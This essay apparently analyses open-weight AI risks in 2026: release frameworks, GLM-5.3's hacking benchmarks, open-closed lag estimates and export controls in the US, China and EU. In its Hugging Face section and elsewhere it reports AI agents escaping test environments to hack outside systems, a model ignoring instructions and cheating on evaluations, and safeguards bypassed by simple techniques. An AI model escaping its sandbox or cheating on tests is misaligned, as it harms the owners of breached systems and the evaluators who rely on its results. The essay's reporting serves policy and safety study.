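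Few companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems, so Arrow's argument for funding basic research applies to this work too. Casper and colleagues call for open research methods and evaluations as well as open weights. They also object that some major developers hinder outside safety tests with legal terms or technical barriers.

### Rules for deciding on a release

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* turns many of these ideas into advice for developers. Its authors work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. The framework covers only open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach those of the best models, so it would not affect most small releases.

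The framework recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also recommends a lower danger threshold for open weights than for closed models, because the developer loses control after release. The threshold should depend on how well society can defend itself. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, would make it harder to misuse a model that can provide detailed information about viruses. If the developer later changes the training data, the training method or the model's tools, it should retest the affected abilities.

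The results place a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish a model in the green zone if both the original and likely modified versions pose an acceptable risk. They should restrict access or release the model in stages if it is in the yellow zone, and suspend release if it is in the red zone. If a model is found to be in the red zone only after release, the developer can no longer fix the problem alone, and other organizations, including websites that host models, have to limit the damage.

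These rules are more specific than a general promise to be careful, but the framework has no formula or fixed score for weighing the model's abilities, its likely users, the setting and society's defences together. METR's complaint about OpenAI therefore applies here too, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer changed its threshold to permit a release unless it published that threshold before testing. The advice is also voluntary, and one of the two organizations behind it has a commercial interest in releasing models.

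Under the framework, developers should review their thresholds periodically to account for the rising baseline. But another recommendation works against this by tying the amount of testing to how an open-weight model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one that is well behind needs only light checks. As closed models improve, a model of the same absolute ability will qualify for lighter checks each year, even if society has become no better at defending itself. A fixed list of dangerous abilities that always require a full worst-case test would prevent this, however far ahead the closed models are.

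## GLM-5.3: an open-weight model with advanced hacking ability

In OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, no model completed a simulated attack on a whole network without help. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). These tests differ from OpenAI's, but Irregular had never seen an open-weight model do better. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, is a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI.

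### Eleven days before the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the weights would be held back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Meanwhile, customers could pay to use the model on Z.ai's servers, and selected security partners tried it in controlled environments. By comparison, OpenAI had taken almost nine months to release GPT-2 in full.

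Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it was surprised by how much the model improved at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, so all the improvement came from further training. This matters for worst-case tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss because it suggests that a well-equipped group can add a great deal of hacking ability to a finished model. In OpenAI's tests, extra training barely improved the model's hacking. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough computing power and skill could have tried what Z.ai did.

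The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early. The delay could have helped by improving the safeguards or by giving defenders time to fix flaws, but it seems to have done little for the safeguards. A month later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

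Z.ai did give defenders some help by offering to scan open-source projects for flaws. By 18 August, its public register listed 2,436 findings in 269 projects, but it had published only 53 of them, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the Italian technology company noze. The rest were still secret, which normally means that the software's makers need time to fix them. Eleven days were probably too few for most, since the customary period is 90. Once the weights were out, attackers could use the same model to look for the same flaws.

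The register is also a poor measure of what GLM-5.3 can do alone. One security company, Clouditera, submitted 56% of the findings, and university laboratories submitted hundreds more. Such work takes a lot of human checking. In an earlier experiment that noze describes, AI agents produced 759 crashes in programs that developers had already patched. Only 35 still occurred in the latest versions, and human reviewers confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

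The licence lets almost anyone use, change and sell GLM-5.3. According to a later article, noze's *GLM-5.3*, companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before offering the model as a service. The review requirement doesn't stop criminals from running their own copies, and it may discourage large cloud companies from hosting the model, though they are among the hosts best able to watch for misuse.

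### What the hacking scores measure

Z.ai's model card compares GLM-5.3 with its predecessor and with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on three public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Make a program fail by triggering a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into attacks, with more credit for more powerful ones | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
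| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Build working exploits for ordinary programs, part of Chrome and the Linux operating system | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 181 of 869 | 216 of 869 |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little, although it drew attention. It led Fable 5 by about ten of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be luck. The score also depends on how much the model is told about the flaw at the start. In the original CyberGym paper, one older model solved 3% of the tasks with the least information and 17% with the most. Z.ai's model card does not specify how much information GLM-5.3 received. The other two benchmarks test skills closer to what an attacker needs, and the American models were well ahead on both.

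Speed may also have affected the ExploitGym scores. Z.ai calculated the time that each model used from its usual speed, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. If so, and ignoring time spent on other steps, the limits allow

2 hours × 3,600 × 115 = 828,000 tokens for GLM-5.3, and

6 hours × 3,600 × 40 = 864,000 tokens for Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks in two hours and 70 in six. With about the same number of tokens, GLM-5.3 still solved more tasks, 105 to 70, but the two-hour scores exaggerate its lead. noze instead interprets the footnote to mean that every model got the same number of tokens, in which case the two-hour scores need no correction.

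Other organizations have since broadly confirmed these findings. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had put the older model at 21.4% on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's figure of 24.4%. In September CAISI tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

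Evaluators also have to check how the model reached an answer. In separate tests by Irregular, it repeatedly ignored instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026). Z.ai blocked most websites during its own hacking tests so that the model could not look up solutions.

### How far open models are behind

Governments want to know how long they have before a dangerous ability in a closed model becomes available for download. The usual method is to find the earliest closed model that did about as well as a new open-weight model and count the months between their releases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied this method to GLM-5.2 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

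AISI first gave the model 70 fairly short tasks, such as attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest suit somebody with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally take an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI then tested whether it could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. One of these has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert some 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then got stuck, so that overall it reached about as far as the older Opus 4.5. The release dates give

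June 2026 − February 2026 = 4 months on the short tasks, and

June 2026 − November 2025 = 7 months on the networks.

Rounding to whole months makes the second figure slightly too high. AISI trusts it less than the first because it had fewer networks to test on than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at following a long plan. Similar tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

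A full attempt on a network also cost less with GLM-5.2, about $46 compared with $85 for either Opus model. These networks had no security staff trying to stop the attack, so an attempt that succeeded there might fail against a well-defended company.

CAISI used a statistical method that can compare models even if they took different tests. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that

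chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model 400 points above that difficulty succeeds 91% of the time. CAISI found that the closed model nearest to GLM-5.2 on this scale in hacking was again Opus 4.6, from February. The nearest in overall ability was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in general ability by an average of four months.

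| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's two figures measure different abilities, so they don't contradict each other. Any estimate of the lag depends on which closed models it includes, because companies now reserve some of their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to Mythos Preview. Including such models makes the estimated lag longer and better shows what defenders with special access can prepare for.

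The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a programming test that nobody outside CAISI had seen, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It is also uncertain whether open models lag more in hacking or in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in hacking, while Epoch's figures put the best open models closer in general ability.

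The lag also grows between open-weight releases. If a model is four months behind at release and its successor comes out three months later, the lag reaches seven months before it falls. An estimate made on release day will therefore show a smaller lag than an average over the year. For these reasons, the increase from AISI's July figure to Epoch's October one is not evidence that closed models extended their lead.

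None of these figures predicts how quickly an open model will match a sudden advance. In April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that open models might not match them on the same schedule. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai later reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The setups were not identical, but on this benchmark defenders had only about four months before anyone could download a model that scored nearly as high.

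### General ability without the same hacking ability

A model can be close to the best at general tasks and still be far behind at hacking. On Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks, Kimi K3 scored 60 points, the same as GLM-5.3 and one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 full exploits.

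Zero out of 41 does not mean that Kimi K3 could never do it. If its true success rate on such tasks were 7%, it would still fail all of them with a probability of

0.93^41 ≈ 5%.

But even 7% would be far below the closed models' rate of about 49%. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark and that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so it failed for lack of skill. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That is plausible, because a developer can hardly copy exploit-writing from a closed model that refuses to write exploits. The test could not establish the cause, however.

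Z.ai's training had the opposite effect. GLM-5.3 scored 7 points higher than GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, a moderate improvement, but more than doubled its ExploitBench score. General benchmarks would have given little warning of this jump in hacking ability, so evaluators have to test hacking directly and repeat the tests after further training. Kimi K3's poor result in July is little guide to how well it could hack if somebody trained it as Z.ai trained GLM-5.2.

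### Warnings from companies that sell closed models

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's announcement. In Anthropic's report of 29 September, Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own and considerably increased what malicious people could do, though it could also help defenders. They contrasted Z.ai's policy with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Trusted defenders had used that model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

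Both companies sell closed models and would benefit if customers or governments turned against open ones, so outside evidence is important. CAISI, Irregular, Epoch and Japan's institute have provided plenty of it on GLM-5.3's ability. Anthropic's comparison of safeguards found that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude. This is less informative than it looks, because even if GLM-5.3 had stricter refusals, people could have removed them from their own copies.

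CAISI found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious questions, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Defenders may have good reason to request the same work, so stricter refusals would also hinder legitimate research.

Z.ai replied that attackers already have plenty of targets and defenders need an "open shield". It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. DeepLearning.AI's article argued that Kimi K3's failure on ExploitBench suggested the alarm might be exaggerated. That was a fair point about open-weight models in July, but it is weak for GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the benchmark to Kimi K3's 32.2%. A defender who had needed an open model gave a more convincing reply.

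### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. When Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to investigate, their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits the model with containing the attack, but Axios says only that it helped with the investigation.

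A safeguard could mistake a defender for an attacker, because an investigator has to ask what a malicious program does and how the intruder might proceed, and an attacker could ask the same questions. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organizations use their most capable models for security work, but a company in the middle of an attack may not have registered. An open-weight model also runs on the defender's own machines, so the defender doesn't have to send passwords or customer records to another company.

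The case supports releasing the weights of models as capable as GLM-5.2, which was sufficient for the work. It supports releasing GLM-5.3 less strongly, because that model's largest gains were in writing exploits. Defenders also use exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, but they could do much of that work through Z.ai's service or a partner programme. The stronger argument for publishing the weights is that a company, and possibly a government, would control that access and might refuse it when defenders most need it.

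### Measured ability and observed attacks

Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox flaws into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. Firefox is open source, so its developers may publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. This delay is an old problem, but exploiting it used to take scarce expertise.

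The experiment did not harm anyone, and a criminal would still have to bring victims to a malicious page, avoid detection and profit from the attack. There is much less evidence that criminals have done this with an open-weight model. In August researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios does not name the model, and it may have been closed, because an open-source agent (the software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands) can run on a closed model. The attack also became known before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Investigators do not seem to have publicly identified GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 as the attacker's model in any attack.

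Some of the best-documented break-ins by AI that summer involved closed models. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of agents escaping from tests and hacking outside systems. These accidents during evaluation show that models can break into real systems, but not how often criminals use models to do so. They also show that keeping weights private does not by itself keep a model under control.

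The lack of confirmed attacks with open-weight models is weak reassurance, because such attacks would be hard to identify. A company that runs a closed model can notice suspicious requests, trace the account and publish what it found. Z.ai receives no record of what GLM-5.3 does on other people's machines. Victims usually see the commands that an intruder ran, but these may look the same whether a person, a closed model or GLM-5.3 wrote them. By 2 September, a week after the release, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 94,000 times.

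## The 2026 proposals to restrict open weights

Governments had been arguing about open weights for months when Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Some American officials wanted to punish Chinese laboratories that released strong models, while officials in Beijing discussed how much those laboratories should be allowed to release. The year's first major restriction, however, applied to two closed models.

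### The June order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

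The interruption was brief, but it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train it. The legal basis was open to question because customers received only the model's answers, not its weights. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the department had said that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that a company in any country could run on its own hardware. Z.ai had almost certainly begun preparing the release before the order, but the order gave foreign customers a good reason to want a model that the US government could not cut off.

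### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for web page programming, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the strongest closed models and promised to publish the weights on 27 July.

Before that date, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes both officials and concludes that the administration had settled its internal debate in favour of action. Other reports suggested that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight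 models at all.

These measures would have very different effects. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, as the NeurIPS dispute showed. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to obtain American technology, but it would not stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3, because a download sends Moonshot nothing. Full Treasury sanctions would forbid most dealings with the company, including payments for its service. They might not cover downloads, because the Berman amendment exempts imports of informational materials, and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as one. A ban on using the model would need a separate legal basis, and criminals would be much less likely to obey it than law-abiding companies.

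### The letter and Anthropic's reply

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies answered with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 250 organizations eventually signed it. Google and OpenAI had not signed at first but joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

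On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights the same day.

| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do they increase competition? | Yes, among model developers and also in chips, cloud computing and applications | Yes, at least for some uses |
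| Do they give users more control? | Yes. Users can protect their data, adapt a model and avoid dependence on one supplier | Yes |
| Does wide access favour defenders? | Yes. Defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and many teams can find and fix flaws | Not necessarily. The opposite is at least as likely, and biology is the greatest worry |
| Does openness help people develop safeguards? | Yes, because more researchers can examine and improve the models | Not necessarily. Guardrails are very hard to apply to open weights |
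| What should be done about distillation? | Use targeted laws and contracts against unlawful extraction, but leave the ordinary technique alone | Use targeted measures to stop industrial-scale operations |
| Should testing before release be compulsory? | They support evaluation but do not ask for a compulsory test. Protections should respond to demonstrated harms | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

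The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Amodei accepts most of the economic case, and the signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They differ most on what should happen before a release. NTIA warned in 2024 that if developers or regulators wait for proof of harm before adding protections, the proof may come too late. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability earlier, but the signatories have reason to worry that a vague test would become a ban in practice.

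Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position between the two. It calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This seems right, because the benefits of openness justify careful regulation of open models, but not an exemption from rules that apply to equally capable closed models.

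The companies' commercial interests do not show which side is right. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and cloud companies earn money by hosting those models. Anthropic loses customers to open models, and two of Amodei's proposals, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would slow its Chinese competitors. But Amodei also argued against a ban that would have protected Anthropic from competition, and OpenAI and Google signed the letter although they mainly sell closed models.

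### What evidence could settle

Whether open models help attackers more than defenders is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields. In software, researchers could record, for each major open release, how quickly defenders fix the flaws that the model finds and how quickly attackers exploit them. The comparison would have to include small organizations that install updates late, because a published fix does not protect them until they install it.

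The risks are harder to measure in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Experiments can measure whether a model helps people with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but not how fast a country would produce and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus. That part of the judgment has to rest on evidence from past epidemics.

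Both sides can cite existing research on safeguards. Outsiders have used open models to find weaknesses and to test the filtering of training data, as the signatories would expect. But outsiders have also removed most safeguards from open models with little further training, which supports Amodei. Experiments can show whether researchers can build a safeguard that still works after capable opponents have had the weights for months, and the results so far favour Amodei.

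How much distillation matters is also a factual question. Amodei thinks it lets Chinese laboratories come within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips. Uren quotes Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, as doubting that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks its effect is overstated. Ball's view carries some weight because OpenAI has itself accused a Chinese laboratory of distillation. Moonshot could help settle the question by training the same base model with and without the disputed material, but it has little reason to publish the result.

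No experiment will settle which danger matters most, because people could accept all the same measurements and still disagree about that. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. The signatories worry more about a few companies controlling a technology that everyone depends on.

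### Why export law leaves published weights alone

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict sending certain goods, software and technology abroad and sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the country. They generally do not cover technology or software that its owner has published, meaning that the public can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Papers in libraries and files on public websites both qualify. A foreigner therefore normally needs no licence to obtain weights that a laboratory has posted for anyone to download.

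The government kept this principle when it first tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule had a broad exclusion for published weights, according to the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox*. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

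*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. That is too broad, because the June order shows that the Commerce Department can demand a licence for particular closed models, but it is much closer to the truth for published ones. The department could try to narrow the exclusion, but an American developer might then challenge the rule as a restriction on speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the US Constitution protects computer source code as speech. People cannot read weights as they can source code, which makes weights less like speech, so the outcome would be uncertain.

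There is also a practical reason to treat files and chips differently. Suppose that a control stops 90% of the advanced chips on their way to a country. Its laboratories lose 90% of that computing power. Now suppose that a control had stopped 90% of the first 94,000 downloads of GLM-5.3. That would still have left

94,000 × 10% = 9,400 copies,

each as good as the original and free to copy again. Few companies can make advanced chips, and smugglers have to move each one physically. Unreleased weights also sit on a limited number of computers, which their owner can guard. Just Security argues that controls on open-source models would be porous and proposes choosing how to release each model according to its risks.

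The think tank R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls access to an ability or merely sends people to another supplier. For most current abilities, a restriction sends people elsewhere, because several laboratories are only months apart. A delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders use it, but a rule that binds only American developers causes little delay when Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open models.

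### Openness and control in Beijing

The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. In the same speech, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), a specialist in Chinese technology policy argues that observers who heard only the support for open source misread the speech. The Chinese government has long insisted on both development and security, and it had not yet decided how to balance them for open weights.

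China's Commerce Ministry had already begun to consider limits. Reuters reported on 7 July that it had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, with options including a ban on public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Later in July, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting companies about controls on training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). However, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors to the Shanghai conference that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Both accounts can be true, since a ministry may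 discuss a restriction with a few companies without deciding on it.

Beijing has much to lose from a ban on open releases. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, so Chinese laboratories benefit when developers elsewhere improve their models. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to leading models, and let banks, ministries and the armed forces run a model offline on secret data. Cheung and Wang therefore see open weights as part of China's security policy rather than an exception to it.

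Webster thinks the risk of dissidents using a powerful model is unlikely to change the government's mind, because they would still have to reach people through platforms that the state monitors closely. The risk of cyberattacks on Chinese targets is more likely to change it. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people had enough computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale. That gives some protection against widespread misuse, but one well-funded group could rent the machines, and smaller models keep improving.

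### The draft export controls of October

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. They invited comments until 15 November and introduced a requirement to register certain exports until the final list takes effect.

A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

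- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The developer of a restricted model would need a licence to export it. Models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information, and offered as a service would also be restricted, whatever their size. If the developer had used "core data", the most sensitive category, the draft would prohibit the export.

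The draft controls exclude technology that is already public, so Kimi K3 can stay online although it exceeds the size limit. According to 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), future open releases could receive automatic licences. The ministry told Xinhua that exporters in such cases could basically go ahead as soon as they had filed. The developer of a model like Kimi K3 would therefore have to apply before publishing it, but would normally get permission at once.

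The temporary duty already works similarly. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It must tell the ministry the recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. These requirements suit a sale better than a free download by strangers. Even so, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement, according to 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

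Under the draft, installing a restricted model that is not public on a foreign customer's computers counts as exporting it, but selling access through an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests to the model), a website or an app does not. The draft thus seems aimed more at transfers of secret technology and company takeovers than at open releases. It followed the government's decision in April to block Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

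The most important uncertainty is how the draft's rules on hacking would apply to general models. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws. A model like GLM-5.3 can do some of both. If the ministry treated such a model as prohibited technology, automatic licensing would not help its developer. If it applied the prohibition only to specialized attack software, a laboratory could publish an equally capable general model after filing a form.

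Automatic approval gives the government notice of a release but does not test the model's safety or capabilities. But the ministry would then have an approval procedure to which it could later add conditions, a much smaller step than creating a licensing system from nothing.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act places fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones. A developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts developers from both duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A downloadable model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids some uses or excludes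 large companies.

The exemption from documentation does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The developer must also protect the model against theft, which serves no purpose once anyone may download the weights.

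These rules apply to developers anywhere who place a model on the European market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model. A developer can comply by cutting off access to a closed model, but if it has published the weights, it can remove only its own copy. European law is therefore most useful before a release, and its influence on a foreign developer depends on whether that developer has something to lose in Europe.

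### Making release depend on tests

Several proposals fall between banning open weights and leaving them alone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest matching a model's openness to its assessed risk. According to Cheung and Wang, the Chinese legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers in May 2026. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic technology. Advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that bear directly on national security would in principle stay closed.

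Much depends on how a regulator assigns a model to a tier. Computing power is easy to define, but it is a poor guide to danger. The base model for DeepSeek-R1 used 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Chinese one, yet R1 came close to the best closed model in mathematics. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most of the company's 2026 models also used fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold based on computing power will miss a growing number of capable models as developers learn to train them more efficiently.

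China's top-ten condition would cover an efficient model, but the result depends on which ranking is used. In July, Kimi K3 ranked first, second or third, depending on the index. A model also leaves the top ten when enough competitors overtake it, without becoming less dangerous. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the list, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Removing them makes sense for protecting a commercial lead, but it is a bad rule for preventing harm.

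A better threshold would be based on specific abilities, such as completing an attack on a defended network or giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Regulators could use computing power and general benchmarks to decide which models to test for these abilities, and use the test results to decide what their developers may release. The threshold would still need careful wording. The Chinese researcher Huang Li has proposed barring the release of any model whose weights could help people find flaws in software, which would cover many good programming models, including ones that defenders need.

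CNAS warns that an open model approved under a badly set threshold will spread around the world. A false alarm only delays a harmless model until a second test clears it, so the threshold should leave a margin for abilities that testers failed to bring out. Testers also have to fine-tune open weights the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The CCTV-linked commentary argues that testing a model is far cheaper than training one, so many research institutes and government bodies could do it. This is true of ordinary evaluations, but a thorough attempt to bring out dangerous abilities takes specialists and a lot of computing power. Government institutes such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have some of this expertise and no product to sell. A developer's own tests are useful evidence, but leaving the final decision to the developer would repeat METR's problem with gpt-oss,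 where outsiders could not see how close the model came to the threshold.

An outside institute could run such tests between a model's announcement and the release of its weights. Moonshot and Z.ai each announced a model eleven days before publishing its weights, and customers could use it as a service in the meantime. The institute could examine the model the same way, but it would need the weights to fine-tune it fully. A Chinese laboratory might give them to an American institute if it was certain to publish them a week later. It would be much less willing if a bad result could stop the release, because it would then have given a secret model to a foreign government.

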